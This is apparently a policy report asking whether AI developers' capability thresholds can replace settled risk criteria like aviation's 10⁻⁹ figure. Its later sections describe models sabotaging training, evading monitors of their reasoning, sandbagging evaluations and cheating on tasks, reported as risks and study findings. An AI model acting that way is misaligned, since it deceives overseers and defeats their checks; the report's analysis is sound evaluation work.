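# Can Capability Thresholds, Compute Thresholds and Risk Tolerances Stand In for Settled AI Risk Criteria?

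## What would an outside reviewer need in order to judge an AI developer's risk decision?

A risk criterion is a standard, set before a decision, for how much risk of a given harm is acceptable. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power use such criteria to judge whether a design is safe enough to operate. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, face a comparable decision about whether to release a system that might help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. No regulator or standards body has settled how much of this risk is acceptable. Developers, lawmakers and researchers have instead proposed thresholds for dangerous capabilities and training compute, and numerical limits on risk. Whether any of these can replace a settled criterion depends on how such a criterion helps a reviewer judge a decision, and civil aviation is one of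 the clearest examples.

### The aviation criterion

The U.S. Congress has charged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) with setting minimum safety standards for aircraft. Under the rule in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), each "catastrophic failure condition" in a large airplane's systems must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. The legal definition of a catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Such a condition is legally extremely improbable if it is not expected to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes of that type.

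The number comes from the guidance that accompanies the rule, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), in which "extremely improbable" means an average probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, or less. Milder failures may be more frequent, up to about one in ten million per flight hour for a "hazardous" condition, which might kill or seriously injure a few people, and one in a hundred thousand for a "major" one, which significantly reduces safety margins. Suppose that 1,000 airplanes of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. A failure condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour would then have about a 9 percent chance of happening at least once in the fleet's life.

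British regulators worked out the figure for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated, roughly, that a tenth of those accidents arose from the design of airplane systems. That gave a limit of one in ten million per hour for all system failures combined. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an airplane has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

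10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The criterion began as an accident count and two rough assumptions. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values, reasoning that airplanes designed this way have had an acceptable safety record in service. The criterion's authority now comes more from those decades of service than from the original calculation.

A manufacturer that wants a certificate for a new airplane supplies the evidence. Its engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, in which they identify what would happen if each of the airplane's functions failed and grade the severity. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, they usually prepare a detailed analysis, often with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from the bad outcome to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. Suppose a catastrophe requires two failures, one of which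 can go undetected for many flights. If the undetected fault is present 1 time in 1,000 and the other failure occurs once per million flight hours, the combined probability is 10⁻⁹ per hour and the design meets the guideline. The engineers also have to justify their assumptions, data sources and methods, and support the analysis with ground, flight or simulator tests where necessary.

The FAA then decides whether the design complies. Its reviewers can dispute the failure rates, or argue that the two failures are not independent because one fire or one loss of power could cause both. If they find a single failure that leads to catastrophe, they normally reject the claim, whatever the calculated probability. The FAA treats meeting the probability figure as some evidence of compliance but not necessarily enough, and as plainly insufficient where relevant experience indicates that the failure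 can occur. A manufacturer that wants a different standard has to ask the regulator for an exemption or a finding of equivalent safety, and cannot adopt a laxer standard in its own analysis.

This example shows the differences between several terms that writers on AI risk often conflate. The harm is the death of people aboard. The probability is an estimate of how often a failure leading to that harm will occur. A safeguard, such as a backup hydraulic system, lowers the probability or limits the damage. The risk tolerance is the highest probability of a stated harm, over a stated period, that the decision-maker accepts, which here is about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition. The risk criterion is the whole standard, which includes both that tolerance and a non-numerical rule, the ban on single failures.

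A risk criterion does not always need a probability. The FAA exempts some emergency-evacuation equipment from its probability requirement because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate its likelihood. It instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability for that equipment. A mature field can therefore accept substitutes for a risk estimate. But here the regulator chose the substitute, and it applies only to a small part of an airplane whose other systems remain under the general rule.

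### Nuclear power and the core-damage benchmark

US nuclear regulators worked for decades without a numerical standard for acceptable risk. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 called for "adequate protection" of the public but did not define the term. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by Hossein Nourbakhsh for the advisory committee on reactor safety at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how early regulators made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about hypothetical accidents and required several layers of protection, but did not directly address how safe reactors had to be. Until 1975 they had no method for calculating a reactor's overall risk.

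After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the advisory committee urged the NRC to consider numerical goals as yardsticks for engineering judgement. The Commission adopted a set in 1986. One was that a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all the other accidents to which Americans are generally exposed. Such a goal is hard to apply to an individual plant because the risk depends on the weather, the evacuation and who lives nearby. Core damage happens earlier and is easier to model. In *SECY-89-102*, Chilk (1990), the Commission's secretary, told the staff that a core-damage probability below 1 in 10,000 per year of reactor operation appeared to be "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging the rules on accident prevention. At exactly that rate, 100 reactors would average one damaged core per century.

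The benchmark is less binding than the aviation figure. In the same memorandum, Chilk recorded the Commission's view that risk calculations were still too uncertain for numerical objectives to serve as licensing requirements. NRC staff later used the 1-in-10,000 figure when assessing changes to existing plants. A plant's operator may support such a change with a probabilistic risk assessment, which models the accident sequences that could damage the core and how often each would occur. The staff then base their decision on their independent judgement of the entire application.

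Even in nuclear licensing, what counts as safe enough remains an open question. In March 2026 the NRC (2026) issued Part 53, its first new licensing route for reactors in decades. Applicants who take it propose their own overall risk measures and performance objectives, according to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a commentary by the law firm K&L Gates. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* argues that the rule provides no single, transparent standard of acceptable safety, which leaves applicants with flexibility but also uncertainty. The institute advocates for nuclear power, so its objection suggests that a missing criterion is a problem for the companies seeking approval as well as for the people reviewing them.

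### Why frontier AI has no settled criterion

Aviation's figure started from a count of accidents. No frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind that most worries developers and governments, so analysts have no rate to start from. The lack of a rate alone would not rule out a criterion. Reactor engineers also had few severe accidents to count, and they estimated the risk by modelling chains of smaller failures, in pumps, valves and power supplies, whose rates they could measure. An analyst could try the same with AI. A chain for a biological attack might run from a malicious user who gets past the model's safeguards, through useful technical help, to the acquisition of materials and a successful release. Researchers can test the early links but have hardly any data on the later ones. The links are also not independent in the way a fault tree needs, because a person, unlike a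 valve, can look for another route when one fails.

The system under review also changes. An aviation certificate covers an approved design, and a manufacturer that modifies the design has to reassess it. An AI developer can retrain a model after release, connect it to new tools or let it work for longer without supervision, and users find ways to get more out of it that nobody tried before release. A test result from the week of release may therefore describe a different system from the one in use six months later. Aviation has a milder version of this problem, since the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex, highly integrated systems. It lets manufacturers rely partly on disciplined development processes that catch errors in requirements and design. But aviation engineers can check a design against written requirements, whereas an AI model's abilities emerge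 from training and its developer discovers many of them afterwards.

Specialists also disagree about threat models, meaning accounts of who or what would cause a harm and by which steps. A model that answers expert questions well is alarming if the main obstacle to making a biological weapon is written knowledge, but much less so if it is practical laboratory skill. Reviewers who disagree about the obstacle can accept every score in a test report and still draw opposite conclusions about the danger.

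Even with better measurement, someone would still need the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable on behalf of the people who would bear it. According to the NRC history, the nuclear advisory committee's 1980 proposal treated setting safety criteria as a mainly social and political task. Congress gave the FAA the power to set minimum standards for aircraft. No body with comparable authority has set an acceptable level of catastrophic risk for frontier AI.

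The lack of an agreed standard for acceptable risk limits what independent review can achieve. Suppose a developer estimates that releasing a model adds a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack with mass casualties, and judges that acceptable. A reviewer agrees with the estimate but considers the risk far too high. They have no factual disagreement to resolve and no standard to appeal to. The reviewer can only substitute one judgement for another, and the developer may fairly ask why the reviewer's should prevail. Approval has the same weakness, because the reviewer may simply share the developer's appetite for risk. Separate funding and full access to the model would make the reviewer harder to influence, but would not provide the standard.

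### Three substitutes and five tests

A capability threshold describes a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, a computer's basic arithmetic steps), above which legal duties apply. A numerical risk tolerance, as researchers have proposed it for AI, would directly cap the probability of a stated harm, much as the aviation figure does.

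A capability threshold, compute threshold or risk tolerance can stand in for a settled criterion only if it is checkable, meaning that competent outsiders given the same evidence should reach the same conclusion. Five tests can help establish whether a measure is checkable. The tests are this report's own, and no regulator has issued them. The aviation criterion illustrates each one.

The standard should be fixed in advance, because a developer free to set it after seeing its own test results could always choose one that those results meet. An aircraft manufacturer can read the definition of "extremely improbable" before it starts designing, and the FAA changes its rules in public. It proposed the latest revision in December 2022, took comments, and issued the final text in August 2024.

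A reviewer should be able to check an AI developer's risk decision against outside evidence. FAA reviewers can question the data and assumptions behind a manufacturer's estimate and compare the estimate with the service record of similar airplanes. A reviewer who sees only the developer's summary and conclusion can check little more than whether the conclusion follows from the summary.

Reviewers should be consistent with one another. Shared definitions and recognised methods of analysis help, as does the effort of the FAA and its European counterpart to align their requirements. Perfect agreement is too much to demand, because even settled fields rely heavily on judgement. The FAA acknowledges that data on component failures are typically too imprecise for accurate probabilities, and it allows a calculated value to miss the 10⁻⁹ figure by a factor of three, or sometimes more. It does not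 consider numerical estimates of crew error feasible. For very simple and conventional installations, it may accept experienced engineering judgement without any calculation. The aviation criterion still narrows the argument. Two engineers who disagree about a fault tree can usually trace the dispute to a particular failure rate or a doubtful claim of independence, and they do not have to settle how many deaths are tolerable first.

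The measure should be tied to harm. Aviation regulators classify failures by their effects on the airplane and the people in it, and they permit lower probabilities for worse effects. A precise measure is not enough without this link. An inspector can weigh an airplane very accurately, and heavier airplanes tend to carry more people, but the weight is of little use in predicting whether the flight controls will fail.

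Lastly, the verdict should lead to a stated action. If a manufacturer cannot show that a catastrophic condition is extremely improbable, the FAA can withhold its finding of compliance, and the manufacturer has to change the design or produce better evidence. Where safety depends on finding a hidden fault in time, the FAA also requires maintenance checks after approval, which the manufacturer must write into the airplane's airworthiness limitations.

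## What do developers' capability thresholds say?

Frontier developers publish their capability thresholds in policies called frontier safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the policies of twelve companies. Most of the policies share an if-then structure. The developer starts with a threat model, which describes how AI could contribute to a particular harm, then works out what ability would make that harm more likely and sets that ability as a threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer applies stronger safeguards. These might be filters that block dangerous answers, or tighter protection of the model's weights, the numbers a thief could copy to run the model without filters.

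One threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the ability to help people with only basic training make weapons from known biological or chemical agents. Such help could lead to more frequent terrorist attacks with these weapons. Once a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI has to protect its weights to a stated standard and put safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it outside the company.

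OpenAI sets thresholds only for risks of "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Frontier AI must plausibly be able to cause the harm, and the harm must be new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy, and evaluations must be able to track the capability that would cause it. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement meet these conditions, and OpenAI sets two thresholds for each. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a model at the "Critical" threshold creates a meaningful risk of a new route with no ready precedent. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August 2026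 that OpenAI would revise the framework, but OpenAI was still applying these definitions in September.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds. They concern known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels. To write one, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and defines the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow them. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe.

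### Biological and chemical weapons

All three companies have a threshold for models that help people with limited skills or resources to make weapons of a known kind. Anthropic's applies to a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High threshold applies to a model that gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating a known threat. "Counterfactual" here means compared with what the novices could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

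A model could meet one of the two definitions without meeting the other. Suppose it helps a biology graduate grow a dangerous pathogen but can't help them spread it. The model meets OpenAI's definition because it has helped a novice create a threat. Anthropic's definition also covers deployment, so a reviewer could reasonably conclude that the model doesn't meet it.

Under Google DeepMind's definition, a model reaches the level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help, in a set of reference scenarios, to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. In statistics, expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so an extra 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 100,000 people is an expected 100 deaths a year. The attack would be severe by most standards, but the definition leaves open whether a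 reviewer should compare the 100,000 deaths or the expected 100 with the severe scale. Google DeepMind's new Tracked Capability Level covers the same actors and scenarios where the harm could be significant but not severe. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* assessed a model against both levels.

Anthropic's threshold for weapons that nobody has yet made depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, could use the model to design and deploy such a weapon when it would otherwise have needed to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must have the potential to do at least as much damage as COVID-19, and the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model can cross OpenAI's Critical threshold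 by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or by completing the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat with laboratory tools and no human intervention.

Anthropic is relatively specific about the safeguards for known weapons. It promises to maintain or improve protections including classifiers (smaller AI models that screen requests and answers), vetting for customers it exempts from screening, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the screening. For novel weapons, it plans to cover more kinds of use with protections that are at least as strong.

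### Cyberattacks

None of Anthropic's four thresholds deals with cyberattacks. OpenAI's High threshold applies to a model that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" (reasonably well-defended) targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this vague and points out that a model might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates anything.

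A model equipped with tools reaches the Critical threshold if it can, without human intervention, find and develop working "zero-day" exploits for flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Zero-day exploits attack flaws that the software's maker does not know about. A model also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

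These conditions are demanding if read literally. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that its model Astra had become the first to meet the Critical threshold. It paraphrased the definition as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, which leaves out "of all severity levels" and "critical". A public summary doesn't need to repeat every condition, but a reviewer would have to know whether OpenAI's staff applied the full definition or the paraphrase.

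Google DeepMind's definition is hardly usable without further interpretation. A model reaches the level if it provides "sufficient uplift" with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Uplift is how much more successful people are with the model than without it. How much uplift is sufficient depends entirely on the harm that would follow, so a reviewer has to estimate that harm before deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold meant to warn of it.

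### Sabotage by the models themselves

Anthropic's third threshold concerns harm that a model might cause without a malicious user. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and conceal what they are doing. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could, if directed to, carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The most likely setting in the near term is an AI company, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

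Whether a model crosses this threshold depends partly on how it is used. The same model could be below it while answering customers' questions and above it after the company lets it manage training runs. A laboratory test alone cannot show whether the model has crossed the threshold, because the reviewer also needs to know what the model can access inside the company and how closely people check its work.

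Google DeepMind has a Tracked Capability Level for a similar danger. A model reaches it when its stealth and its awareness of its own situation are good enough that, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The definition depends on both the model's abilities and what the assessor knows about them. A better test could remove a model from this level without any change to the model, and a company that tested less would have more reason to place its models there. This errs on the side of caution, but two companies could correctly reach different verdicts on the same model.

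The *Preparedness Framework* has no threshold for sabotage, though OpenAI lists a model's ability to undermine safeguards as a subject for research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with Californian and European law, describes three tiers of loss-of-control risk. A model in the middle tier can match an expert human on long, complex tasks and reliably evade detection, including by people or systems that monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. The same document restates the High and Critical definitions for weapons and cyberattacks as Tiers 2 and 3, but with a much lower bar for harm of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI therefore has two standards for severe harm, its own and one that follows the law.

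### Automated AI research

Anthropic's fourth and most elaborate threshold covers models that can fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. These fields include energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. Anthropic currently evaluates only AI research, which it considers easier to assess and dangerous enough on its own, because much faster AI progress could quickly bring about all the other threats.

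A model can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at up to five times their cost. If those employees cost $2 billion a year, models that could do all their work for up to $10 billion a year would qualify. An outsider with access to Anthropic's accounts could check the costs, but full replacement is harder to establish because Anthropic would have to stop relying on its researchers to demonstrate it. Until then, a reviewer has to extrapolate from the tasks that models already do.

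The other way is through "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic defines as a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Its example starts with a year in which a developer trains with 3 times as much computation and improves its algorithms so that each unit of computation achieves 3 times as much. The combined gain, which Anthropic calls the effective scale-up, is 9-fold. At double the rate, the developer would make two years of such progress in one:

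- baseline: 3 × 3 = 9-fold in a year
- double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year

Two years of 9-fold improvement multiply to 81-fold rather than adding up to 18-fold, because the second year's gains build on the first's. Anthropic notes that doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily have this effect, because twice the input does not always produce twice the progress.

A reviewer applying the test would first have to measure current progress. With access to the company's records, the reviewer could easily count computation. Algorithmic improvement is harder to measure because someone has to estimate how much computation the old methods would have needed to reach the same performance, and the estimate can vary with the task. The threshold refers to "aggregate capabilities", so the reviewer also needs a way to combine a model's performance in many areas into one measure.

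The baseline is harder to establish. Anthropic compares the current rate of progress with both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three generations of models. An effective scale-up of 40-fold in a year would fall well short of the threshold if the baseline were 9-fold, which puts the threshold at 81-fold, but would pass it if the baseline were 6-fold, which puts it at 36-fold. Two reviewers could therefore agree about everything that happened that year and still disagree about whether progress passed the threshold, because they differ about how fast research would have gone without AI. As models do more of the work, the last period without their help also becomes more distant and less useful as a guide.

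The reviewer then has to judge whether automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling, since more staff, more computation or a general rise in productivity could also have contributed. Finally, the reviewer has to forecast whether the trend is likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic can also declare the threshold met when it merely expects the doubling.

Even the meaning of "without AI" has caused difficulty. If AI tools kept progress at the usual 9-fold a year when it would otherwise have slowed to 3-fold, they would have doubled the rate of progress, because 9-fold progress takes two years at 3-fold a year. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that it would not consider the threshold crossed in this case, because the overall pace is constant and the trend might simply continue. The company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and it acknowledged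 in the same update that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, Anthropic (2026) had already conceded that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their thresholds at other points. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical threshold is either a superhuman research agent or a full model generation of improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Google DeepMind has one level for a model whose use leads to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and another for a model that could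 do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

If AI tripled the pace of progress, it would probably meet Anthropic's threshold of a doubling but would not meet OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold increase. Whether it met Google DeepMind's threshold would depend on what "substantially" means.

### Measurement and judgement

Most of the definitions combine something that an outsider could measure, given enough access, with a word that calls for a decision.

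| Threshold | What an outsider could measure | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | How often people with basic technical backgrounds complete safe practice tasks with and without the model | How large an increase counts as "significantly help" |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber | The number of working exploits and the amount of human help | Which systems are "hardened" and "critical", and how many are "many" |
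| Google DeepMind, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Success in the reference scenarios | The probability and size of the attacks that would follow |
| Anthropic, automated research | Payroll and the cost of running the models | Whether the models could "fully substitute" for the staff, and how fast progress would be without AI |
| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | The time between models | Which improvements are equivalent to a generation in 2024 |
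| Google DeepMind, stealth | Success at evading basic monitoring in tests | How much doubt is enough to say "cannot rule out" |

In the cases that matter, whether a model crosses a threshold usually depends on the words in the right-hand column. Suppose that 20 of 100 biology graduates complete a practice task with ordinary tools and 35 of another 100 do so with a model. Statisticians can say whether chance is a likely explanation for the difference, but not whether 15 extra successes per hundred people amounts to significant help with a weapon, because Anthropic has given no figure. Likewise, an inspector who confirmed that a model broke into 6 of 20 well-defended systems could not tell from OpenAI's definition whether that is "many".

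A numerical threshold would still require some judgement. Anthropic's factor of five is exact, but someone has to decide whether the models could do the work. OpenAI's use of 2021 tools as a baseline is more helpful, because an experimenter can give one group only those tools. The baseline also stays fixed as models improve, whereas a comparison with the tools currently on sale would make each new model look less dangerous as its rivals caught up.

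### Who makes the final decision

Each company interprets its own definitions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The officer also interprets the policy. The officer and the chief executive report their decisions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside the board. Both bodies must explicitly approve the risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, which is the risk that Anthropic's models add to the risk already posed by other companies' models.

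At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision. This is a stronger formal check than advice, but it applies only if the directors choose to intervene.

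Before Google DeepMind can externally release a model that has reached a threshold, "the appropriate governance function" must approve the remaining risk. The company describes legal, compliance and safety reviews but does not identify who makes the final decision. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the new Tracked Capability Levels but calls the governance section thin and criticises the continuing reliance on internal judgement.

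An aircraft manufacturer also interprets the rules when it prepares its safety analysis, but the FAA can reject that interpretation. None of the three frameworks gives an outside body that power.

### The case for flexible wording

Developers have practical reasons for leaving their definitions open. Anthropic admits that it cannot currently specify in much detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold or which safeguards will then be needed. Its most accurate tests change often. A test chosen a year ahead may miss a danger that nobody had thought of, or give a positive result at a capability level well below the dangerous one. The company had earlier required its board to approve evaluations beforehand and found this impractical.

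The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Anthropic found specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", and now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make, such as a strong case that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Google DeepMind may wait until a model reaches a capability level before deciding on protections, so that it can account for the threats at that time. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) attributes the difficulty of matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power to the complex behaviour that emerges with each new level of capability.

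Precise thresholds can also be wrong. Nobody knows how many more attacks would follow if a model raised novices' success rate by 15 percentage points instead of 10, so a company that picked either figure could create false confidence. A published test would also give developers a target to stay just below.

These are good reasons for leaving the choice of test open, but they do less to justify vagueness about the result it has to show. In aviation, the FAA accepts several kinds of analysis, but the manufacturer knows what each has to show. A developer could similarly commit to a specific increase in novices' success as its threshold and let its scientists improve the experiment each year. The figure would be partly arbitrary, as the assumption of 100 failure conditions per airplane was, and the developer could revise it openly as evidence accumulated. Anthropic itself acknowledges that flexibility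 has a drawback, because one organisation's view of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It suggests that third parties should eventually decide which developers' arguments are adequate.

### The thresholds and the five tests

The thresholds are fixed in advance only in the sense that anyone can read them before a developer trains its next model. The company that has to meet a threshold can also rewrite it. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy after consulting the trust, and the company changed the wording of a threshold in three updates between April and July 2026. OpenAI's leadership decides on updates to its framework after the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. There may be good reasons for a change, but outsiders can't be sure that the definition in force during training will still apply when the results arrive.

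Outside evidence helps more with some thresholds than others. A skilled tester with full access to a model could check whether its exploits work. Assessing the thresholds for automated research depends much more on information inside the company. Google DeepMind, for example, plans to use evidence of its own progress in accelerating research to assess whether it is near them. Outsiders therefore have the least evidence about automated research, where both Google DeepMind and Anthropic recommend some of their strongest security.

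The thresholds are weakest on consistency, because reviewers with identical evidence could differ over what counts as "significantly", "many" or "substantially", and the definitions give them no way to resolve the disagreement. Better data can settle a dispute about how often an aircraft component fails, but not one about how much help is significant. Reviewers would still agree on extreme cases, since a model that gives novices no advantage is clearly below the threshold for known weapons and one that lets most of them succeed is clearly above it.

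The thresholds are better linked to harm. OpenAI quantifies severe harm, Anthropic uses COVID-19 as a comparison for novel weapons, and all three companies derive their thresholds from accounts of how a catastrophe could happen. But the definitions don't set a maximum acceptable probability, so a reviewer who agrees that a model makes an attack more likely would still have to decide what probability is too high.

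OpenAI states most clearly what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it can end the halt by completing it. Before releasing a model that reaches the High threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It may relax these safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker protection, as long as OpenAI discloses the change, stays more protective than the rival, and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

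Anthropic separates its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry. For automated research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of critical development work and published risk reports, but it does not commit to meeting the industry recommendation unilaterally. It promises to delay development when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when they all have strong safety measures that it has yet to match, and reserves the right to pause in other circumstances. Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for each Critical Capability Level but can accept a lower one if, for example, it matches the protection that other developers give to similar models. Even a reviewer who was certain that a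 model had crossed a threshold therefore often could not say exactly what the developer had to do next.

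## How does a test result become a verdict on a threshold?

Developers write capability thresholds in words, but most of their tests produce numbers, so getting from a test result to a verdict takes several decisions. Developers start from the threshold and a threat model, and choose a proxy task, which is a safe, measurable substitute for the harmful act nobody can test. They then try to get the model's best performance on that task, a step researchers call elicitation, and record a score. They compare the score with a cut-off, ask experts what the comparison means, and decide whether the model has reached the threshold. A mistake at any step can reverse the verdict, and an outsider who sees only the score and the verdict cannot find it.

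| Link | What the developer decides | What an outsider would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | How to read words such as "significantly" | The working definition that the testers used |
| Threat model | Who might cause the harm, and what stops them now | The scenarios, and the evidence that the supposed obstacles are real |
| Proxy task | Which safe task resembles the dangerous steps | The task, or a report from a trusted expert who has examined it |
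| Elicitation | How hard to push the model, and with what tools | The version tested, its tools and time limits, and full records of its attempts |
| Score | How to grade and count the attempts | The grading rules, the raw results and the margin of error |
| Cut-off | What score would be a cause for concern | The figure, the reason for it and the date the developer chose it |
| Expert judgement | How to weigh results that conflict | The experts' qualifications and their separate opinions, including dissents |
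| Verdict | Whether the model is below the threshold, above it or impossible to place | The written argument from the evidence to the conclusion |

### From a threshold to a task

A tester first has to decide whose abilities to measure and what to compare them with. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises developers' frameworks on both counts. The frameworks often leave unclear whether the attacker is a novice or an expert, so a developer that tests with novices could miss how much a model helps a skilled hacker. Most also compare a new model with AI systems that are already available, so the baseline rises as models improve. OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools stays fixed, but it becomes harder to recreate each year. A control group has to work without the AI-written answers that search engines now put above their results.

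The tester then needs a task. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body for frontier developers, describes the common methods. The cheapest compares the model's scores on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) with those of an earlier model that the developer judged safe, and can take a few days. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can overcome a specific obstacle, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill, and can take a couple of weeks. The most realistic and most expensive method is a threat simulation, in which people might attempt a long portion of a safe version of the harmful process, with and without the model.

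A bottleneck assessment can mislead if the tester chooses the wrong bottleneck. The Forum gives the example of a model that fails a test of inventing new biological threats but could still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) described a proxy task with a weak link to the real one. A widely used benchmark tests whether a model can find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Ho and Berg also found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological evaluations at the time, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's.

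### Getting the model's best performance

A score shows what a model did in one set-up. An attacker with more time, better tools or cleverer prompts may get more out of it, so scores usually understate what a model can do. Developers therefore test versions that rarely refuse requests, sometimes train them further on the dangerous subject, and give them tools and extra time to reason. How far to go depends on what a realistic attacker could do, so this step also depends on the threat model.

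The developer may also test a different version from the one it releases. Some developers are exploring testing a snapshot from earlier in training, then checking automatically that later changes made little difference. According to the Forum, those checks are not yet reliable. Even an accurate score goes out of date as users find better techniques.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. In the worst case, a model deliberately performs badly, which researchers call sandbagging. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, a defence of testing by a biosecurity organisation that writes such tests, lists this as a problem that nobody has conclusively solved. Sandbagging undermines reassuring results the most, because a model that hides its ability gets the same low score as one that lacks it, and asking more questions would not separate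 the two.

An outside tester can look for signs of sandbagging. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The review also caught many cases of cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading. An outsider could not have learned any of this from the scores. Reviewing a model's reasoning works only as long as that reasoning is a fair guide to what the model is doing.

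### Scores, cut-offs and expert opinion

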